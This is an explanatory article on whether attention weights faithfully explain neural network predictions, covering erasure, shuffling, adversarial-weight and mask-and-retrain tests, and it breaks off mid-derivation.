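# Do attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, and how does model capacity affect the answer?

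## What is an attention weight, and what would it mean for it to explain a prediction?

Attention is a way for a neural network to combine information from different parts of its input. (A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples.) For each part of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of an image, the network computes a non-negative number called an attention weight. It then averages the parts, counting those with larger weights more heavily. The weights in each average add up to 1.

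Researchers often draw the weights as a heatmap over the input, with the most heavily weighted words in the strongest colour. They have disagreed since 2019 about whether the heatmap shows which words produced the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against reading it that way in *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to their tests in *Attention is not not Explanation*. In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still described the question as contested.

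### One attention layer

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced the weighted average to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and their output got worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and colleagues kept one vector for each source word and computed a new weighted average of those vectors for every word of the translation.

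A text classifier can use the same device once, just before its output. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder turns them into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, one for each position. In the models that Jain and Wallace mainly studied, the encoder is a recurrent network, which reads the tokens in order and carries a running summary from each to the next, once forwards and once backwards. The attention layer then compares each $h_t$ with a query vector $q$, which in question answering represents the question, and produces a score $e_t$. The rest is short:

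$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\exp(e_s)}, \qquad c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c)$$

The left-hand formula is the softmax function, which makes every weight $\alpha_t$ positive and makes the weights sum to 1, so every token gets at least a small share of the total. The middle formula is the weighted average. On the right, a classifier with parameters $\theta$ turns the average into a prediction, and $\sigma$ converts raw scores into probabilities.

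The weight $\alpha_t$ scales the vector at position $t$, called the value vector, but does not show how large that vector is or which way it pushes the classifier. A three-token example illustrates this. Each value vector is a single number, the output is the weighted average of these numbers, and a positive output means a positive review.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Contribution (weight × value) | Output with this weight set to 0 | Output with this weight set to 0 and the others rescaled to sum to 1 |
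|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The output is 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.37. Token 1 has 0.7 of the attention weight but contributes only 0.07, less in absolute size than token 3. Token 2 contributes the most, but a heatmap of the weights would highlight token 1.

The last two columns show that which token matters most depends on how one changes the weights and which effect one measures. If one sets a token's weight to zero and leaves the others alone, the output changes by exactly that token's contribution, and token 2 has the largest effect. If one also rescales the remaining weights, removing token 1 changes the output most, from 0.37 to 1.00, because the weight on token 2 rises from 0.2 to about 0.67. By that measure, the attention weights rank the three tokens correctly. Under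 either procedure, though, only removing token 2 turns the output negative and flips the decision.

### Self-attention in transformers

Current language models are mostly transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. Here every position computes its own weighted average over the positions of the same text, which is why the operation goes by the name of self-attention. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value vector. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ fixes the weight, and the weight multiplies the value vector at $j$:

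$$A_{ij} = \underset{j}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The number $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Without the division, vectors with many entries would give large scores, and the softmax would enter a range where its gradients are too small for training to make much progress. Models that generate text from left to right also set the score of every later position to minus infinity, so its weight is zero.

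A transformer layer runs several such computations side by side, each with its own matrices. These are the attention heads; the original transformer had eight in each attention layer. The usual formula joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one output matrix, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this equals a plain sum in which each head adds its own piece. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Leaving out some normalising steps, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

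$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the feed-forward output. Each layer only adds to what was there. The vector at a position is therefore the token's original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have written at that position, and Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream.

All of this makes a heatmap harder to read than in the one-layer classifier. For one thing, there is no single set of weights. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) examined each head in the base version of BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. A 20-token sentence gives this model 144 × 20 × 20 = 57,600 attention weights, so anyone who draws one map has to pick a head or average over many.

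After the first layer, the positions also stop standing for single words, because attention has moved information between them. Geva and colleagues note that attention is the only part of a transformer that does this. In layer 10, a weight on the position of "film" is a weight on whatever information the previous nine layers have gathered there. This spread of information is called mixing, and it isn't unique to transformers. Bahdanau and colleagues described each of their encoder's vectors as holding information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words nearby.

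Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it moves. The query and key matrices determine the weights, and other matrices determine the content, so in the three-token example the 0.7 and the 0.1 would come from different parameters.

### Why people read the weights as explanations

The model computes attention weights as part of every prediction, so obtaining them takes no extra work. Each token gets one weight, which looks like its share of responsibility for the prediction. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that attention gives an explicit token-to-token map that resembles human reading, whereas a recurrent network's internal state is opaque.

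The first persuasive pictures of attention weights came from machine translation. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and took the bright cells to show which English words were more important for each French word. In translating "European Economic Area", the model placed the weight for the French word "zone" on "Area", two words further on, as a bilingual reader would expect. In translating "the man", it placed weight on both English words for the French article "l'", which also makes sense because the form of the article depends on the noun after it.

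Another early example comes from medicine. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built a model to predict heart failure from the health records of about 264,000 patients, and used its attention weights to identify the influential past visits. Jain and Wallace later listed this paper among those that claim interpretability for attention, but Choi and colleagues did not rely on the weights alone. To find which diagnosis or drug within a visit mattered, they multiplied the attention weights by the learned effect of that item on the output, the same arithmetic as the contribution column in the table above. They also used recurrence only to compute the weights, and not in the vectors to be averaged, because they held that recurrence there hinders interpretation.

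Vaswani and colleagues wrote that self-attention might have the "side benefit" of making models more interpretable, and showed examples of heads whose patterns seemed to follow sentence structure.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction or, in testable terms, what the output depends on. The paper illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation.

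Human approval of an explanation cannot establish whether it is faithful. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions with them, although none of the heatmaps reflected how the model reached its answer. Conversely, when a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation should identify what caused it. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, count such an explanation as a success even though the output is wrong.

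This confusion still matters in practice. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audits heatmaps from medical models that combine images and text. It checks whether the highlighted area overlaps the region a radiologist would mark, and separately whether covering patches of the image changes the output. A map can pass the overlap check even if the model didn't use the highlighted area, and only the covering test can reveal this. Every image-and-text model failed at least one of the audit's checks.

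Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They called for degrees of faithfulness by model, task and type of input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if its importance scores predict, within a stated margin, what happens when one intervenes on the model, provided that training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention. The second condition is hard to meet because an ordinary model has rarely seen inputs with words missing, so a strange output after a deletion may be due more to the unfamiliar input than to the importance of the deleted word.

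### Three claims about attention weights

"Attention explains the prediction" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

*The ranking claim* is that inputs with higher attention weights matter more to the output. Serrano and Smith make this claim about the vectors that enter the attention layer, not the original words. Their version is easier to satisfy, because the encoder may already have mixed in so much from other words that a vector no longer represents the word at its position.

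*The dependence claim* is that different weights would have given a different prediction. Jain and Wallace expected this of any faithful heatmap.

*The mechanism claim* is that attention weights fully show how the model reached its output. Few people defend this explicitly, but a heatmap captioned "why the model said no" implies it. A transformer's attention weights leave out the content that each head moves and everything the feed-forward networks do, so the claim is false. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the related argument that researchers offer attention as *an* explanation, not *the* explanation.

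Either the ranking claim or the dependence claim can hold without the other. In the table, the output depends on the weights, since swapping the 0.7 and the 0.2 raises it from 0.37 to 1.32, but the weights misorder the contributions. If all three tokens had the value 0.37 instead, the contributions would be 0.259, 0.074 and 0.037, in the same order as the weights, but the output would be 0.37 whatever the weights were. A model whose encoder has made all positions nearly alike is close to this second case.

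### How researchers test the claims

Most of the evidence comes from changing something inside a model and watching the output.

**Erasure** removes an input, or sets its attention weight to zero, and measures how the output changes. It provides evidence about the ranking claim. Serrano and Smith rescale the remaining weights after each erasure, because otherwise the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that didn't occur in the classifier's training. The table shows how much rescaling can change the results.

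**Counterfactual attention weights** replace the weights the model computed, while the vectors they multiply stay the same. They are the natural test of the dependence claim, but one trial is not enough. In the three-token example, swapping two weights changed the output a great deal, but setting all three to one third gives 0.367, almost exactly the original output, even though equal weights remove the original ranking. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the parameters that produce the weights are trained with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand may be ones the model would never compute.

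These experiments repeatedly use two measures of how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance (TVD), used here to compare output distributions, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is often used to compare two sets of attention weights, and its maximum is about 0.69 in natural-log units.

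**Head ablation** replaces the output of a whole attention head and measures the effect on the model's output. Michel and colleagues substitute zeros. Kadem and Zheng describe a variant that substitutes the head's average output over a dataset, which is less likely to produce activations unlike those the model normally processes. Removing a head can also alter the attention patterns of heads in later layers, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) distinguishes a full ablation from one that leaves those later patterns intact. Ablation measures how important a head is, but even an indispensable head's weights can be a poor guide to which tokens matter.

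**Attention knockout** blocks attention from one position to another at chosen layers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Geva and colleagues set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity in every head, over a window of neighbouring layers. The softmax then redistributes the lost weight among the other positions, so knockout is effectively erasure with rescaling inside a transformer. It blocks only the direct route, so information that reached a third position in an earlier layer can still arrive from there.

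### Capacity, and where the parameters sit

A model's capacity is the range of functions it can learn. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, illustrates this by training a small two-layer network five times at each of several widths, or numbers of hidden units. Every run with four hidden units classifies the data perfectly. If the network has too few, it can't represent the required function, so more training doesn't help. Adding layers also increases capacity, and some functions can be represented far more compactly by a deep, narrow network than by a shallow, wide one. In models of text, connections between positions add capacity too, because they let the network respond to combinations of words.

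For attention, where the extra parameters are matters as much as how many there are. Parameters before the attention layer, in the embeddings and the encoder, determine what each vector contains. If they mix information between positions, a weight on one position may in effect be a weight on its neighbours. Inside the attention layer, more heads or a more flexible scoring function let the weights distinguish more finely between tokens, while a richer value matrix lets a token's effect differ more from its weight. Parameters after the layer turn the average into an output. In the three-token example, this last step left the average unchanged, so the tokens' contributions added up. If the step is a non-linear network, one token's effect can depend on which others are present, and no list of separate contributions will be exact.

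*RETAIN* deliberately uses recurrent networks to compute the weights and a single linear step to produce the vectors they weight. A transformer does not separate these parts as clearly. In the original design, an encoder layer with vectors of length 512 has about 1 million parameters in its attention matrices and about 2 million in its feed-forward network, consistent with Michel and colleagues' estimate that attention holds roughly a third of the parameters in the models they examined. The feed-forward network sits between one attention layer and the next. Each added layer therefore puts new parameters before some attention weights, inside the computation of others, and after the rest, so comparing a small transformer with a large one does not show which of these additions changed the faithfulness of the attention map.

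## Do the inputs with the most attention matter most to the output?

The inputs with the most attention usually matter more than an input picked at random, but they are often not the ones that matter most. The first evidence came from two 2019 studies of text classifiers. Jain and Wallace checked whether attention weights rank a text's words in the same order as other measures of importance. Serrano and Smith erased attention weights and measured how the output changed. Both tests can make a faithful ranking look unfaithful. A later method, which masks words and retrains the model, gives attention good scores on some of the tasks where the early correlations were lowest.

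### Correlation with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace gave every word three scores. The first was its attention weight. The second was the absolute size of its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the word's input value changes slightly. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradient, so it leaves out any effect the word has by shifting attention. To get the third, the leave-one-out effect, they deleted the word, reran the whole model and recorded the total variation distance between the old and new outputs.

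They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau. To compute it, one takes every possible pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the same word first. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. In the three-token example above, the attention weights rank the tokens 1, 2, 3, while the absolute contributions rank them 2, 3, 1. The two rankings agree on one of the three pairs, so tau is −1/3. Measuring importance instead by removing a weight and rescaling the others gives the order 1, 2, 3 and a tau of 1.

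The table gives the average tau between attention and each of the two other measures in models with a bidirectional recurrent encoder (a BiLSTM). A range means that the average differed between predicted classes.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Tau with gradients | Tau with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of single sentences | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 |
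| ADR Tweets | Spotting reports of drug side effects | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | World or business news | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | Diagnosis from hospital records | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | Chronic or acute, from hospital records | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 |
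| CNN | Questions about news articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 1 | Artificial questions that need one fact | 8 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| bAbI 2 | The same with two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| bAbI 3 | The same with three facts | 421 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

A tau of 0.40 means that attention and gradients order 70% of word pairs the same way, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. For 20 Newsgroups the share is only 54% to 57%. On SST the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so attention tracked the gradients well in some sentences and hardly at all in others. In the hospital records the correlation was statistically significant for every document, but with about 2,000 tokens even a weak correlation is significant.

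A low tau could just mean that any two measures of importance disagree, so Jain and Wallace compared gradients with leave-one-out directly. These two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average, and SNLI was the only exception. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention agreed less because the recurrent encoder mixes information across words. Correlations with attention were indeed much higher in models whose encoder processes each word separately.

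### Is agreement a fair test?

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out effects are not the truth about a model, and that how strong a correlation would have to be is subjective. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption behind the comparison. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five datasets and applied five established methods for scoring the importance of each token. On the BiLSTM, attention again agreed with the established methods less than they agreed with each other, with an average tau of 0.18 compared with 0.43. For DistilBERT, the researchers combined the attention weights across layers into one score per token. The established methods barely agreed with each other on this model (0.11), and attention agreed with them slightly better (0.17). If faithful methods had to agree, at most one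 of these methods could be faithful on DistilBERT.

Kendall's tau also counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Suppose five words in a 100-word review drive the prediction, and attention and a perfect measure of importance both rank those five first, in the same order. If their rankings of the other 95 are unrelated, tau is about 0.10, because pairs among those 95 make up 4,465 of the 4,950 pairs. That is roughly the value for 20 Newsgroups, even though attention in this example ranks the five important words correctly.

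Something similar happens with real heatmaps. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a film-review sentence for which nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically", yet the average tau between them is 0.01. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson's correlation instead because it compares the scores themselves, so tiny differences in score don't become large differences in rank. Switching may not change much, since Neely and colleagues report similar results with Pearson's correlation.

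Jain and Wallace anticipated the objection that irrelevant words add noise to the comparison. They replied that this noise should lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much, and it did not. The reply has some force, but gradients and leave-one-out both measure how sensitive the output is to a word, so they could agree even about words with tiny effects. Attention might differ from them mainly over words that hardly matter. Comparing only the top few words would help settle this, but it requires choosing how many words to count.

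Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation, and suggested checking whether explanations match human intuition for the intended use. That would measure plausibility but leave faithfulness untested. Erasure is a more direct test of faithfulness because it doesn't rely on comparing attention with another explanation method.

### Erasing attention weights

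Serrano and Smith tested trained classifiers that predict question topics (Yahoo Answers) or review ratings (IMDB, Amazon and Yelp), with five or ten possible classes. Most of their published figures are for a hierarchical model, which first averages the words in each sentence and then averages the sentences. They erased weights only in the second step, where each weight belongs to a sentence. For each text, they erased one weight, rescaled the others and ran the rest of the model again.

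Their simplest comparison was between erasing the input with the highest weight and erasing another chosen at random. Erasing the top input nearly always changed the output distribution more. In the exceptions, the two weights were usually close, and so were the effects. This supports the ranking claim, but the difference in weight was a poor predictor of the difference in effect. Even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

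The predicted class changed less often. In the recurrent hierarchical models, neither erasing the top weight nor erasing a random one changed it in 89.6% of the Yahoo texts, 84.2% for IMDB, 87.1% for Amazon and 87.7% for Yelp. When only one of the two erasures changed the class, it was usually the erasure of the top weight. On Yahoo, only the top weight's erasure changed the class in 8.7% of texts, and only the random weight's did in 1.3%. Serrano and Smith were surprised that the class so often stayed the same, since these models typically attend over ten or fewer sentences. They suggested that the evidence is spread out; for example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

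Erasing several weights in turn gets around this. Ideally one would find the smallest set of inputs whose removal changes the decision, and ask whether those inputs have the highest attention weights. But a text with 20 sentences has about a million possible sets. Serrano and Smith instead removed inputs from the top of a ranking downwards until the decision flipped, and counted how many they had removed. They compared four rankings:

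- the attention weights
- a random order
- the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

If another ranking flips the decision with fewer removals, attention has not found the smallest set.

Ranking inputs by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, and ranking them by gradient usually took fewer still. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking found a smaller set than attention in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, texts where the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often took a few fewer removals than the gradient alone.

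The three-token example shows why. The gradient of the output with respect to a token's weight is that token's value, so the gradient ranking starts with token 2, whose value is 2.0, and removing it flips the decision immediately. The attention ranking starts with token 1. Removing token 1 raises the output from 0.37 to 1.00, which makes the original decision firmer, and the decision flips only after the second removal. Attention weights leave out the tokens' values, and this omission also matters in current language models. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) tested four rankings by removing tokens from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raw attention weights did worse than the three rankings that took account of the value vectors.

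This also means the test somewhat favors gradients. An input that counts strongly against the final decision influences the output, but removing it will never flip the decision, so a ranking that puts it near the top needs an extra removal. Serrano and Smith acknowledged that their definition of importance was strict in this way. However, in 14 of their 24 models, including those without an encoder, removing only the input with the top gradient flipped the decision less often than removing only the input with the top attention weight. The gradient's advantage came from texts that needed several removals.

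For many texts, a great many words had to be removed before the decision changed. In some recurrent models that attend directly over hundreds of words, the decision often changed only after all the heavily weighted words and many of the lightly weighted ones had been removed. A heatmap that highlights five words is a poor summary of such a decision, even if it ranks the words perfectly. Decisions changed after fewer removals in models that mix less information between words, which again suggests that the encoder is part of the reason.

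### Redundant evidence

If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either may leave the prediction unchanged, and a leave-one-out test will then give both words a low score. The problem also occurs outside text. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) simulated a linear model in which one variable mattered. Leave-one-out methods found it when its correlation with a second variable was 0.2, but gave it much less importance when the correlation was 0.8, because the second variable could provide much of the same information.

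Attention can only miss a decisive word if the input contains one. *Reading Why* (Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak, 2026) measures how often that happens by trying every single-word deletion. One of its models is a small two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At least one single-word deletion changed this model's answer in about 55% of 1,000 test pairs. In the other 45%, no ranking of the words could have put a decisive word first, because there was none.

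| Ranking | Deleting the top word changes the answer | Deleting the five lowest words changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 55% | 0.3% |
| Attention × gradient | 40% | 3.6% |
| Attention | 34% | 5.2% |
| Gradient × input | 14% | 28.9% |
| Random | 5–6% | 19–20% |

Attention found a decisive word in about three-fifths of the pairs that had one. Gradient × input, a standard measure researchers have used to judge attention, did far worse, and the words it ranked lowest mattered more than random ones. But gradient × input did better than attention in two other models of the same size, built from polynomial operations without a softmax. There it found a decisive word in 43% of pairs, while attention found one in only 31% and 24%. So when attention and a gradient disagree, either may be wrong, depending on the model.

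### Inputs unlike the training data

As noted earlier, erasing words may change the output only because the input has become unfamiliar. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe a test meant to reduce this problem. It blanks each word at random, with a probability that depends on the word's importance score, instead of deleting the top words outright. They found that in the existing version, a method whose scores are high on average keeps more words and can look more faithful for that reason alone. Their correction adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. They also run the test both with the attention weights recomputed after the blanking and with the weights frozen. Freezing them separates the effect of losing a word's content from the effect of attention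 shifting to other words.

A more thorough solution is to make incomplete inputs familiar to the model, as the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires. The models in *Reading Why* partly meet this requirement because their training dropped each word with a probability of 0.1. A model trained without this step can be retrained on the masked texts.

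### Masking and retraining

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted a procedure that Hooker and colleagues had introduced for images in 2019. The idea is that if a measure really finds the important words, a model trained without those words should do worse than one trained without the same number of random words. It works as follows:

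1. Train a model and compute the importance of every token in every text.
2. Replace the top 10% of tokens in each text with a special mask token, which keeps the length of the text the same.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and record its performance on similarly masked test texts.
4. Compute importance afresh with the new model, and mask the next 10%.
5. Repeat until everything is masked, and compare the resulting curve with one for random masking.

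Step 4 deals with redundancy. Given "The movie is great. I really liked it.", an importance measure may first pick out "great". Once "great" is removed, the retrained model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful measure will pick out "liked" next. The original procedure computed importance only once and could leave "liked" in place throughout. The difference was large in the diabetes records, where gradients appeared faithful only under the recursive version. In an artificial problem with four interchangeable informative features among 16, only the recursive version removed the features in the ideal order.

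Madsen and colleagues condense each curve into a score. If $b(r)$ is the performance after random masking of a share $r$ of the tokens, and $p(r)$ the performance after masking the tokens that the measure ranks highest, the score is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \left(b(r) - p(r)\right)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \left(b(r) - b(1)\right)\,dr}$$

A score of 100% would mean that performance drops to its floor as soon as masking begins. A score of 0 means the measure does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. The recurrent models and datasets are the same as in Jain and Wallace's study. Integrated gradients, in the last column, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

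| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| bAbI 1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

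Attention beats random masking on every dataset, though only just on Anemia, where the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 15. It is among the best measures on all of them except SST, and it does especially well on the artificial bAbI questions, whose answers depend on one to three sentences of the passage.

These scores bear little relation to the correlations. Attention scores 75.4 on bAbI 2, where its tau with gradients was only 0.17, but 7.6 on Anemia, where tau was 0.42. Eight datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that attention's ranking can be faithful despite a low tau, or nearly useless despite a higher one. The curves also support the suspicion about irrelevant words. Performance tended to fall most as the first 10% or 20% of words were masked, which suggests that all the measures rank the top words best and become noisy further down.

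Retraining has its own problems. Madsen and colleagues computed importance for the correct label, so the masks can reveal the answer. If the procedure masks "bad" in negative reviews, where it supports the label, but leaves it in positive ones, then an unmasked "bad" becomes a sign of a positive review. They argue that this leak can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but not more. Later work on images, summarised in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), found that the shape of the mask leaks information about the class, and filled in the missing parts instead of retraining. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that a method can score well when one removes the most important inputs first but badly when one removes the least important first. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since every point on a curve needs a newly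 trained model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts it among the more defensible tests, because it controls for the unfamiliar inputs that ordinary erasure creates.

That control replaces the model whose heatmap was in question with a retrained one, which may learn to use words that the first model ignored. A good score therefore applies to a type of model on a type of task and doesn't show that the heatmap of one trained classifier is faithful. Madsen and colleagues also scored the gradient measures on RoBERTa, a transformer, but they left out its attention because there is no single accepted way to combine the weights of many heads and layers into one score per word.

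## Can very different attention weights give the same prediction?

Yes, and in simple text classifiers one can usually find weights that highlight quite different words but barely change the output. This is a problem for the dependence claim (that different weights would have given a different prediction). It is hard to say how serious the problem is, because a trained model might never compute those weights itself.

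### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace ran two tests. In the first, they passed a text through the encoder once and kept the resulting vectors. They then shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times. If one word had most of the weight, a shuffle usually moved that weight to a different word. They computed the output after each shuffle and took the median of the 100 total variation distances from the original output.

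If a heavily weighted word drives the prediction, moving its weight elsewhere should change the output. But for many texts with a large top weight, shuffling the attention weights produced a median change close to zero. In one negative film review, for example, the attention heatmap highlighted the word "waste". The predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01, and shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006.

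The Diabetes records were an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed its output a great deal. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in these records are close to conclusive, so moving weight away from them sharply changes the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found the same in *Staying True to Your Word*. Every change they made to the Diabetes weights reduced the F1 score to 0, which means the model correctly identified no positive cases.

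Tutek and Šnajder also explained why shuffling so often does nothing. The classifier's score before the final sigmoid is a weighted average of scores for single tokens:

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the score the classifier would give if token $t$ had all the attention weight. In one film-review sentence, most tokens, including neutral words, gave nearly the final prediction on their own. The encoder had mixed information between tokens, making the $s_t$ nearly alike, so the weights had little effect on the prediction.

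Roughly the same pattern appears across datasets. On AG News, the average token on its own gave the correct class a probability of 0.89, and shuffling lowered F1 by 3.9 points from 95.9. On Anemia, the probability was 0.57, and shuffling lowered F1 by 22.4 points from 92.4. 20 Newsgroups fits the pattern less well, because the probability was 0.81 but F1 still fell by 14.1 points.

All these tasks involve classifying a single text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the weights in a wider range of tasks and measured accuracy.

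| Dataset | Task | Accuracy (%) | Change after shuffling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | One text | 96.4 | −0.9 |
| SST | One text | 83.4 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | One text | 90.7 | −5.1 |
| Yelp | One text | 66.7 | −7.8 |
| MultiNLI | Two sentences | 61.1 | −27.6 |
| SNLI | Two sentences | 75.7 | −41.0 |
| CNN | Question and article | 63.4 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one fact | Question and passage | 96.1 | −67.8 |

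On SNLI, which has three possible answers, shuffling the attention weights reduced accuracy to about 35%, hardly better than guessing. Translation got worse by a similar degree, with the score on one dataset falling from 31.3 to 1.6.

The design of these models accounts for much of the difference. In the basic two-text model, the classifier receives only a weighted average of one text's vectors. The other text helps compute the weights and can affect the answer only through them, so shuffling the weights removes its influence. The output therefore depends on the weights in these tasks, but the word with the highest weight isn't necessarily the reason for the answer.

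### Searching for distant weights

A hundred random shuffles can easily miss a set of weights that would leave the output alone, so Jain and Wallace's second test was a deliberate search. For each text they looked for $k$ sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(k)}$ that differ as much as possible from the original weights $\hat{\alpha}$ and from each other:

$$\max \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}\big) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)}\big) \quad \text{with } \mathrm{TVD} \le \epsilon \text{ for each set}$$

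The TVD is the distance between the outputs under the new and the original weights. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes to the probabilities of many possible answers add up. In practice, the search used gradient steps with a heavy penalty for exceeding the limit. The reported result was the largest JSD among the sets of weights that stayed within it.

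For a large share of texts, this JSD was near its maximum of 0.69, which is reached only when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. Very different weights were only slightly harder to find when one word had a large share of the original attention. In the film review above, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

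An example from the bAbI questions looks less damaging. The passage is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question asks where Sandra is. The original weights favoured Sandra's "garden". The search moved the weight to John's "garden", and the output changed by 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this unsurprising because the weight had moved to another copy of the right answer.

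Diabetes was again the exception. The search found only nearby alternatives when the model had predicted diabetes, and distant ones when it had not.

### Why such weights usually exist

In the three-token example, the values are 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the output is 0.37. Any other weights that give this output have to satisfy two equations:

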